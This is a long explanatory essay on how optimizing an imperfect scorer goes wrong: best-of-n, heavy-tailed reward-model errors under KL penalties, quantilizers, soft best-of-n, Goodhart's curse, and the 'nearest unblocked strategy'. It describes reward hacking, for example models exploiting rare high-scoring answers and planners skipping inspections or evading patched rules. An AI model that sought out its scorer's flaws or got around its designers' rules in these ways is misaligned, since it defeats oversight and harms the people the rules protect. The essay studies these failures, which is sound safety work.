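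With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the plan is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely however high the score, if the scale is 1. With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio approaches 1 as the score rises, so an extreme score gives almost no information about the plan. The table shows the chance that a plan is good given its score, using Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom as the heavy-tailed case.

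| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

As the search widens, the winner's average true value keeps rising towards the highest possible value if the scorer's errors are normal. If the errors are Laplace, it levels off above the generator's average but below the highest possible value. If they are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to the generator's average, so the search gains nothing. In the heavy-tailed example here, V(n) peaks at 11 candidates. A more accurate scorer with the same kind of tail would pick better plans on average from the same number of candidates, but widening the search would still eventually bring the winner's average true value back to the generator's average.

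A very small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to cause this return. If a scorer makes normal errors on nearly all plans and heavy-tailed errors on one in a million, the heavy-tailed errors still account for the most extreme scores. But the effect appears only when a search has enough candidates to include some of these errors. Gui and colleagues prove that, with n candidates, a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of ranks can change the winner's average true value by at most nδ times the range of possible values. In the five-plan warehouse, exploiting plans make up the top 0.1% of ranks and values range over $10,000, so with ten candidates they can shift the average by no more than about $100. So testing a planner with up to a given number of candidates can't rule out a decline at larger numbers.

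### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains how heavy tails affect which combinations of true value and error produce a large total. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If true value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a total of 10 is far more likely to come from 5 and 5 than from 10 and 0, because each extra unit lowers the probability by a larger factor than the last. With the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, 10 and 0 is about six times as likely as 5 and 5. Nearly the whole total then comes from one of the two, and if errors have the heavier tail, it is almost always the error.

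*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this without an upper limit on true value. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of plans scoring above a threshold returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. If the errors' tail is instead thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these plans grows without limit. Heavy-tailed scores alone are therefore not a reason for concern, since the heavy tail may come from true value.

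Their main theorem is about training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a *reward model*, which has learned to predict human preferences. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, it is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible answers x. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will produce answers that the reward model scores reliably.

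Kwa and colleagues prove that this is unreliable if the scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit. Their construction slightly raises the probability of answers that score above a very high threshold and leaves everything else almost unchanged.

For example, suppose the chance of a plan scoring above x is 1/x³, so the average score is 1.5. Plans that score above 1,000 make up one in a billion. Raising their share to one in a hundred lifts the average score to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the share of plans that score above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, that increase would require a divergence of 150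 nats.

If 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are as good as before, the average true value barely changes unless the rest are extremely good or bad. The score can still rise without limit while users gain nothing. This theorem does not require errors to be independent of true value.

This does not show that training would find such a model. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty, the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which would allow real improvement. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a set level. There, a model can raise its average score by making rare exploiting answers more extreme, and can stay at that level by letting its other answers get worse.

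They suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward as one remedy. This would help in training, but compressing the scores into a fixed range would not help a best-of-n planner, because the scores would stay in the same order. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how many times more likely any action can become. This would block the construction above, which makes some answers at least ten million times more likely.

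Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an optimization method to look for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. The theorem needs the opposite, very high scores with very little divergence.

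The results suggest that these reward models have light-tailed errors. But the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, so it could not rule out a heavy tail further out.

Kwa and colleagues' theorems predict that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value should keep rising as the penalty is relaxed. But in earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true value fell once optimization went far enough. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors were not independent of true value, though they say the reward models may also have had heavier tails.

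### When errors depend on true value

Independence between errors and true value is a strong assumption. It means that errors have the same distribution for every plan, so a plan with a higher true value always has at least as good a chance of winning as one with a lower true value. Best-of-n therefore does at least as well on average as a random choice. A wide search can do worse than chance only if the errors are related to true value.

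Normal errors are enough to make a wide search choose bad plans if the errors vary most for those plans, as in Yudkowsky's ten-action example. Gui and colleagues let the errors' standard deviation depend on true value and prove that, as the search widens, the winner's true value approaches whichever value has the largest standard deviation. If that is the lowest value, the planner ends up choosing the worst plans available. As in the two-class example, the effect of the difference in standard deviations grows with the square of the score, so at high scores it outweighs the difference in means.

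One case they describe is a scorer whose errors are proportional to the size of the true value. Suppose the warehouse formula is typically off by 30%, and plans range from a loss of $5,000 to a gain of $3,000. The worst plans have the largest errors, so by the theorem they get the top scores once the search is wide enough. But a plan that loses $5,000 needs an error of more than five standard deviations just to match the best plan's true value, which happens about once in 20 million cases. Although the theorem is correct, most searches are too narrow for it to matter.

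Errors can cause trouble even if they average zero for every kind of plan. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to overrated middling plans. The true value of these winners approaches the top of the middling range, as the theorem about normal errors implies, rather than falling back to the average, as Kwa and colleagues state. It never goes beyond that range, whereas independent errors would have let it grow without limit.

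Selection can also fail when errors have the same standard deviation for all plans. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct a case where errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every true value, but have the heaviest tails for the worst plans. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the chosen plans falls without limit. A developer who checked only the average and standard deviation of the errors would miss this problem.

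Dependence can also be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study true values and errors that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then among plans that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This keeps rising with m as long as true value varies more than the error, whatever their correlation. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with true value, a + c can be negative. Stricter selection then makes things worse, but only because the scorer ranks plans in the wrong direction from the start. Jointly normal values and errors can't produce a rise followed by a fall, so such a model cannot represent overoptimization.

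They also give an example in which errors have a power-law tail and large errors are more likely when true value is lower. As selection gets stricter, true value falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. In their formula, with the smallest possible error set to 1, a threshold of 10 leaves an average true value of about 1/100 for one tail and about 1/10,000 for a lighter one. A lighter tail is worse here, although it is safer when errors are independent, so measuring how heavy the tail is would not show whether wide search is safe.

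There are reasons to expect the error in evaluating a real plan to depend on the plan's true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that complicated or highly optimized plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. The plans with the most extreme true values would then also have the most variable errors. The paper adds that some very good plans may be easier to check than ordinary ones. For example, a formal mathematical proof can be hard to find, but a computer can check it efficiently.

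## How far selection alone can shift what is chosen

Best-of-n can only return a plan that the generator has proposed. This limits how often a rare plan can win, however bad the scorer is. The limit applies even to the scorers described above that would lead a wide search to the worst plans available.

As in the warehouse, a kind of plan that makes up a share p of proposals appears at least once among n independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, because each draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The winner can be of that kind only if one appears, so

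chance that the winner is of that kind ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 1,000 candidates, a one-in-a-million plan is chosen in at most 0.1% of searches. For a one-in-a-thousand plan, the bound np equals 1, which sets no useful limit, but the exact expression gives a limit of 63%.

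A search reaches the limit when plans of that kind always outscore the rest. The single waybill always outscores the other plans, so it wins 9.5% of searches with 1,000 candidates. In the two-class example, most exploiting plans score badly, so they win only 1.4% of searches with 100 candidates, far below the limit of 63%.

The same limit applies to good plans. Even with a perfect scorer, a planner that compares 1,000 candidates will find a brilliant plan that makes up one in a million proposals in only about one search in a thousand. The limit also doesn't protect against common flaws. In one version of Wahi's five-output model, the scorer gives its highest score to a worthless output that makes up half of all proposals. Best-of-ten selection returns that output 99.9% of the time.

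Since no plan becomes more than n times as likely, the expected harm from the winner is at most n times the expected harm from a random proposal. If one proposal in a million would cost the company $1 billion and the others are harmless, a random proposal has an expected loss of $1,000, and the winner among 1,000 candidates has an expected loss of up to about $1 million.

### Measuring the shift in nats

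Researchers often describe the size of the shift by its KL divergence. If no two proposals tie, the winner's rank u has probability density n u^(n−1), as before, while a random proposal's rank has density 1. The divergence between the two is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million. Many papers used it as the exact divergence between best-of-n and its generator, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely answers, for example, always returning the better one doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every answer is so rare that n draws almost never repeat one. For the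 five warehouse plans and 1,000 candidates, the true divergence is 5.4 nats.

KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, not which plans have gained, so a small value does not guarantee small harm. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worth zero, one of which the scorer wrongly rates at 1. Lowering the overrated answer and one other to 15% each, and raising the third to 70%, gives a KL divergence of 0.280 nats and reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the overrated answer to 40% at the expense of one other answer gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but increases the average error to 0.40.

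Even a huge increase in the probability of a very rare plan barely affects the divergence, as in Kwa and colleagues' construction. If the probability of the billion-dollar mistake rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other plans kept their relative shares, the divergence would be 0.006 nats, and the expected loss would rise from $1,000 to $1 million.

Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence above 2 nats from 20 candidates onward, so the bound exceeds M, the full width of the range. The np limit is more useful for wide searches, if someone knows roughly how rare the dangerous plans are.

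### Why tests with few candidates can miss a flaw

The same counting explains the limit Gui and colleagues put on the effect of a flaw at the top of the ranking. The highest-scoring of n candidates comes from the top fraction δ of scores with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which stays close to nδ until n approaches 1/δ.

Suppose a scorer is wrong only about the top one in 10,000 proposals. With 100 candidates, the flaw affects 1% of searches. If an engineer ran 50 test searches of that size, there would be a 61% chance that none were affected. With 10,000 candidates, the flaw affects 63% of searches.

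Adding candidates can steadily improve results until overrated outputs win too often. In the main version of Wahi's five-output model, the two overrated outputs together make up 4% of proposals. The winner's average true value rises from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.68 with eight, then falls to 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000.

Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates. When the scorer's errors had only a slightly heavy tail (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), the winner's true value rose throughout, although their theorem implies that it must eventually return to the generator's average. Testers who know the true value of every plan in a pool can calculate how best-of-n performs for any n up to the pool's size, but not beyond it.

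### Searches that weaken the limit

The np limit applies to one choice among n independent proposals, but some planners choose among n candidates at every step. Beirami and colleagues analyze a version for language models that drafts n continuations, keeps the best one, drafts n continuations of that, and so on. Each choice can make a given continuation up to n times as likely, so T choices can make a whole answer up to n^T times as likely. The bound on the KL divergence grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

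For example, suppose a plan has six steps, and a harmful plan needs a particular option at each step that the generator proposes one time in ten. The generator produces the full harmful plan once in a million attempts. A planner that compares 60 complete plans returns the harmful one at most 0.006% of the time. A planner that compares ten options at each of the six steps also scores 60 options, but it can return the harmful plan up to 7.6% of the time. This happens only if the scorer ranks the harmful option highest at every step, which requires a scorer that can rank unfinished plans.

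The factor of n^T matters when harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, putting two households' orders on one waybill does little damage, but doing the same for every street leaves only one inspection a day. If each step instead did its own separate damage, and the options at one step did not depend on earlier choices, the expected total damage would grow by a factor of at most n.

A search that builds on its earlier candidates changes p itself. Suppose an exploiting plan combines three changes to the normal routine, and the generator makes each with a 1 in 100 chance, so it proposes all three once in a million draws. With 1,000 independent draws, the plan wins at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that the planner revises its best plan so far, and each revision has a 1 in 100 chance of adding the next change. If every change raises the score, the planner will have all three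 within 1,000 revisions 99.7% of the time.

Training the generator on past winners has a similar effect. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers chosen by best-of-n. If a newly trained model reproduced the distribution of winners exactly, best-of-n with that model would be equivalent to best-of-n² with the original. With 100 candidates each time, two rounds of such training followed by one more selection would match a single selection from a million of the original model's candidates.

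Real training copies the winning plans imperfectly and may also make other plans more or less likely. As Wahi notes, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so training rarely makes new outputs possible. But it can turn an output that nobody would see in practice into one that appears regularly.

An exhaustive search has no limit of this kind. A program that scores all 3,628,800 orders in which a truck can make ten stops will return the highest-scoring one, even if no dispatcher would ever suggest it. Methods that construct high-scoring plans directly also lack this limit, such as the optimization Kwa and colleagues ran against the Starling reward model.

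### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, designed a planner that uses the limit deliberately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this planner, a *quantilizer*, which ranks the generator's plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Drawing 10,000 plans and choosing at random among the best 100 approximates a quantilizer with a q of 1%.

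Within the top fraction, plans keep their relative probabilities, so a plan with probability P(x) under the generator now has probability P(x)/q. Plans outside the top fraction have probability zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(x) is the harm from plan x and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ c(x) P(x)/q = (1/q) × expected harm of the generator

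The expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of plans is at most ten times the generator's, and at most a hundred times if it picks from the top 1%. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Drawing more candidates doesn't weaken it, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-n grows with n.

Taylor also proved that no other planner with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee covers every possible kind of harm, including harm that only one plan causes, so no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely. A planner gets the highest expected score within this limit by making the best-scoring plans 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

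The next table compares quantilizers with best-of-n on the five warehouse plans.

| Method | Average score | Average true value | Chance of choosing the single waybill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | $4,468 | $3,827 | 1.0% |
| Best of 10,000 | $7,632 | −$2,793 | 63% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | $3,221 | $3,154 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | $5,210 | $4,540 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | $7,100 | $400 | 10% |

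The quantilizer that uses the top 1% does better than best-of-n with any number of candidates, which peaks at about $3,900 with 160 candidates, because nine-tenths of that top 1% is the bakery plan. The top 0.1% contains only exploiting plans. The point where exploiting plans replace the bakery plan can't be identified from the scores alone, so choosing q well takes some independent knowledge of true value.

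The guarantee also makes the quantilizer pass up rare good plans. With q at 1%, it chooses a one-in-a-million plan at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if the scorer correctly rates that plan as by far the best. It would play a move as improbable as AlphaGo's Move 37 at most 1% of the time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this sort of restraint to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts planning across the board, and does not expect the added safety to justify that loss.

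The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a related objection about computing power. Each halving of q doubles the number of samples needed, so about 1,000 samples allow only ten halvings. The post suggests that the computing power would likely be better used on a larger model or longer training. One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than planners that don't sample from a trusted source, not safer than the generator itself.

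### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee limits expected harm to a hundred times the generator's, so it offers little protection if the generator's expected harm is already large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but a determined search might turn up only bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

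A common suggestion for the generator is a model trained to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to continue a text by a good and extremely capable person. The model might instead imitate someone who only claims to be good, and this danger grows as q shrinks, because less typical continuations become more likely. A reader's comment on the post describes feeding the model's outputs back in as training data, so that its typical work gradually improves. That would raise performance without lowering q, but the guarantee would then be relative to the new generator rather than to the people it first imitated.

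*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer has a useful guarantee if the scorer overrates the generator's plans by only a limited amount on average and never underrates any plan by more than a fixed amount. Without the limit on underrating, large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

For instance, suppose half of a company's ordinary plans bring in $1 million more than the formula predicts and the other half bring in $1 million less. The average error is zero, so the generator looks safe. But if the top 1% of scores all belong to the second half, a quantilizer choosing from that 1% falls $1 million short of the prediction every time. MIRI lists this as one of the method's weak points. Another is repeated decisions, because T choices from the top fraction q can make a sequence up to (1/q)^T times as likely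 as it is under the generator.

Carey shows that if the scorer can overrate plans only by a limited amount but underrate them without limit, a quantilizer has a worse guarantee than either simple imitation or full optimization. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested the method in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the aim was to travel, and a robot trained on it with a standard learning algorithm leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring recordings of human play. In all three tasks, they did better at the intended goal than the algorithm that maximized the flawed score.

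Quantilizers compared less favorably with simple imitation of all the recordings. The quantilizer that used the top 1% did much better than imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car over a hill and at video pinball. Of the three tasks, only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings was only about four games, and a network trained on so few examples may be a poor copy of the quantilizer in the theory.

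### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines *soft best-of-n*, in which the planner draws n plans and chooses one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is called the temperature. A very low temperature gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random proposal. The method returns only plans that the generator has drawn, so the np limit still applies.

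As the number of candidates n grows, the distribution of the chosen plan approaches a *tilted distribution*, in which each plan's probability is proportional to P(x) exp(score/λ), where P(x) is the plan's probability under the generator and λ is the temperature. No other distribution has a higher average score for the same KL divergence from the generator. The gap between the chosen plan's distribution and the tilted one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it is much larger at low temperatures. For scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.5, the paper's bound guarantees a gap of no more than 0.014 nats with 100 candidates. At a temperature of 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 400,000 candidates.

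Soft best-of-n yields a lower average score than always choosing the top candidate. Khalaf and colleagues regard this as a hedge against errors in the scorer, but note that the user must set both n and the temperature. They propose a simpler method, *best-of-Poisson*, which runs ordinary best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. The user must still choose its single setting, the average number of extra candidates, to suit the scorer's errors, as with a simple cap on n.

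Soft best-of-n, unlike a quantilizer, depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so an extreme score can still dominate the choice. With a very large number of candidates and a temperature of $1,000, the warehouse planner would choose an exploiting plan 12% of the time and earn $2,247 on average, only slightly more than it would earn from a random proposal. At $500, it would choose an exploiting plan 87% of the time and lose about $960 on average. No temperature raises the average above about $2,300, because the exploiting plans outscore the bakery plan by thousands of dollars and every reduction in temperature favors them more.

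## From scoring errors to plans that get around constraints

Quantilizers and soft best-of-n limit how strongly a planner selects for high scores. The alignment argument is that a planner without such limits, and able to search far more widely than the warehouse planner, will tend to choose plans that get around its designers' rules. Some steps in this argument follow from probability theory, while others need a premise about which plans exist.

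### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and named the result *Goodhart's curse*. Designers can't write down everything they care about, so they give a planner a scorer that approximates it. Searching for high scores is therefore also a search for large errors, even though the planner needn't be designed to look for them or be able to recognize them. The errors tend to be largest where the designers' method of training the scorer worked worst. As in the ten-action example, the search favors plans whose scores are unreliable. A more capable planner considers more plans, so it can find smaller flaws in the scorer.

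One possible remedy is for the planner to treat its scorer as a rough estimate and improve that estimate as it learns. Yudkowsky replies that somebody still has to define what the planner is estimating. Learning brings the scores closer to that definition but doesn't correct mistakes in it.

Suppose the designers define human values as whatever human brains want most. At first the planner knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence and avoids drastic plans. Later it understands brains completely and works out that, by the definition, the best plan is to give everyone heroin. People shouting "stop" no longer give it any new evidence. Learning about brains removed the uncertainty that had kept it from choosing this plan.

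Yudkowsky grants that no one has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. If scores and true values are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest score is still the best policy and will probably yield a very high true value. The trouble comes when good plans score fairly well but the highest-scoring plan isn't good. For example, if a scorer counts smiles, a plan that made people truly happy would do fairly well because happy people smile more than usual, but the plan with the most smiles might make nobody happy.

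### Noise and extreme cases

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of these two patterns. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it permits only states of the world where M is above a threshold.

In the *regressional* case, the metric M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for high M produces the optimizer's curse but still raises G on average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the curse unavoidable with any inexact metric.

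In the *extremal* case, the states with the highest M differ from the ordinary states where people learned how M relates to G. For example, height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

An extremal failure can happen because the metric is too simple. If each truck trip the warehouse dropped saved slightly less than the one before, a straight line would fit records of one or two dropped trips but greatly overestimate the savings from dropping twenty. The failure can also happen because the relationship the metric relies on changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The plan that drops twenty trips a week fails this way once the remaining trucks are full.

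They also describe a *causal* case, in which somebody acts on the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades, and an *adversarial* case, in which other people exploit the metric for their own aims. The single waybill resembles the causal case, because it produces the right number of inspections per waybill without anyone inspecting the goods.

An example of Garrabrant's shows that an extremal failure doesn't require heavy tails. Scores and true values are jointly normal and positively correlated, except that no plan exists outside a circle around the average. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of five standard deviations, average true value rises with the score until it peaks at about 2.7, among plans that score about 3.7. The circular limit alone then makes it fall to zero at the highest possible score, 5. An engineer who sampled a few hundred plans would see only a strong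 correlation.

### What probability contributes

Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) points out that selection magnifies small differences between criteria as well as small probabilities. Suppose a program draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, its choice is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and replacing 0.499 with 0.501 makes almost no difference. With 10,000 numbers, its choice is almost always near 1 if it uses 0.499 and near 0 if it uses 0.501.

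The same thing can happen in the warehouse example. If the plan that drops twenty trips were excluded and the single waybill scored $1 less than the bakery plan, the single waybill would almost never win a search of 10,000 candidates. If it scored $1 more, it would win 63% of such searches. In a search of ten candidates, the $2 change would have almost no effect on its chance of winning.

None of this shows that a planner will get around a rule. The next table lists the steps that lead to that conclusion.

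| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The winner's score is too high on average | Probability, if the estimates are unbiased |
| A wider search is more likely to find any given rare plan | Probability, if the generator can propose the plan |
| Some plans that defeat a rule's purpose outscore every plan that respects it | A premise about the plans and the score |
| Some of those plans pass the check for the rule | A premise about the check |
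| Blocking the ones that people notice leaves others that score nearly as well | A premise about how many such plans exist |
| The chosen plan does harm | A premise about true value |

### Blocking plans one at a time

Arbital was a reference website where Yudkowsky explained many ideas about alignment. Its article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on any list, then paying people to administer heroin, then an advertising campaign for heroin. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it can consider more options, and then it settles on something close to the last plan the programmers blocked.

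The warehouse managers might respond to the single waybill by limiting each waybill to 50 orders. The planner could then put a day's 400 orders on eight waybills and still save $7,840 a week, compared with $7,980 before. If the managers required a separate waybill for each order, the planner could combine a whole street's purchases into one order.

Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. First, the planner must be searching for anything that meets some criterion, so that whatever made the blocked plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. Second, the range of possible plans must be too complicated for people to list the similar ones. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess programmers can define checkmate, so they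 don't need to keep patching their program.

How well blocking individual plans works depends on how many different plans get around the rule. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 gets around a rule and outscores every plan that doesn't. If these proposals are all the same plan, blocking it solves the problem. If they are 1,000 different plans, all equally likely, a planner that compares 10,000 candidates picks one of them 63% of the time. After the managers block 100 of the plans, it still does so 59% of the time, and after they block 500, 39%. A rule that covered the whole category would work better, but such rules are hard to write because a category that is easy to name can be extremely complicated, like the set of poisonous molecules.

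One commenter on the page agrees that maximizing a score while penalizing known bad solutions looks hopeless, and so doubts that anyone will build advanced AI that way. Yudkowsky answers that advanced AI will probably end up maximizing something over a wide range of options, even if its designers start from a different idea. The warehouse planner already has the design they both distrust, since it maximizes a score subject to a written list of rules.

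### Why the highest-scoring plans look strange

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the highest-scoring plan to be extreme. He draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training AIs to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring result would be vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces, because a given amount of matter makes the most faces when each is as small as possible.

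In the warehouse, the unconstrained feature is the number of uninspected orders. The savings formula adds $4 for each skipped inspection and subtracts nothing for the risk to customers. Every skipped inspection raises the score, so the top plan inspects as few orders as the check allows. If the formula also subtracted about $6.50 for each uninspected order, its score for the single-waybill plan would match that plan's true value of minus $5,000. Skipping an inspection would then always lower the score, and the top plan would inspect every order, which is also an extreme but is the one the managers want.

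Extreme plans are a problem only if the score leaves out something important. Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be what people wanted. The argument also assumes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a highly capable agent can have almost any goal and won't automatically adopt the one its designers meant.

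Giving an AI a more modest goal does not reliably help. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets full marks for putting at least four buckets of water in a cauldron and nothing for adding more. It could still flood the room, because repeatedly refilling the cauldron raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

This reasoning is about the highest-scoring plan that exists, which a best-of-n search may never come near.

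### When obeying a rule costs score

People write rules to stop a planner from doing something it would otherwise do, so obeying a rule usually lowers the score. Suppose deliveries cost the company $30,000 a week, including $8,000 for inspections. A plan that keeps every inspection can save at most the other $22,000. If the scoring formula measures savings accurately, any plan that scores above $22,000 must skip inspections.

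The real ceiling is far lower, because nobody delivers goods for free. Among the five warehouse plans, the bakery plan, at $5,000, is the best one that keeps the inspections and has an accurate score. By definition, every accurately scored plan above the ceiling gets around the rule. There may be no such plan that passes the check. But if the generator can propose plans that do, a wide enough search will probably find at least one, and whenever it does, it will choose one of them.

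Managers who knew the ceiling could reject every plan that scored above it, and would then get the bakery plan. But they would have to know how much a plan can save without getting around the rule, which is usually what they are running the search to find out. They would also fail to reject any plan that gets around the rule and scores just below the ceiling.

The same effect appears without a sharp ceiling. Suppose 1% of plans get around a rule and the scorer makes no errors about savings. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, averaging 0 for plans that follow the rule and 1 for plans that get around it. The plans that get around the rule then make up 7% of those scoring above 2, 30% of those above 4 and 53% of those above 5. The two groups are equally common among plans scoring above about 4.9, which only one plan in a million does.

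If obeying the rule lowers a plan's score by three standard deviations instead of one, this happens above a score of about 2.45, which one plan in 70 exceeds. The more a rule lowers scores, the less searching it takes to reach plans that mostly fail to serve its purpose.

### A check that misses some plans

In the two-class example, exploiting plans made up 89% of the plans that scored above 5. Suppose the company adds a check that rejects 95% of exploiting plans, whatever their score, and never rejects an ordinary one. The share of exploiting plans among those scoring above 5 falls to about 29%. Among those scoring above 6, it is still about 94%, because exploiting plans outnumbered ordinary ones there by more than 300 to 1 before the check.

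The threshold score above which the two kinds are equally common rises from about 4.3 to about 5.3. One proposal in 62,000 scored above the old threshold, and about one in 7 million scores above the new one.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is exploiting, without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 15% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.8% | 49% |
| 100,000,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |

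The check lets the planner compare about 100 times as many candidates for roughly the same risk. It works very well when the planner compares thousands of plans, but poorly when it compares a hundred million. With a second check that also misses 5%, independently of the first, exploiting plans would fall to 45% of the plans scoring above 6, but they would still be over 98% of those scoring above 7. If both checks relied on the same signs, they would miss the same plans and the second would add little.

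These figures assume that the check is equally good at every score. High-scoring exploiting plans may be harder to catch, for instance if the scorer and the check rely on the same faulty records. If the check caught only half of the exploiting plans above 5, they would make up 80% of plans above that score instead of 29%. Testing the check on randomly chosen exploiting plans would hardly reveal this weakness, since so few of them score above 5.

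The check could also miss a smaller share of exploiting plans as scores rise, because astonishing results tend to get a closer look. To keep exploiting plans to no more than half of the plans above a given score, the check could miss at most 12% of the exploiting plans above 5, 0.3% above 6 and 0.004% above 7. A check that became only somewhat stricter at high scores would therefore not be enough for a very wide search.

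A check that never misses would remove the crossover. Computers can check formal proofs almost perfectly, but they can't verify whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove.

### Would a capable planner look for its scorer's mistakes?

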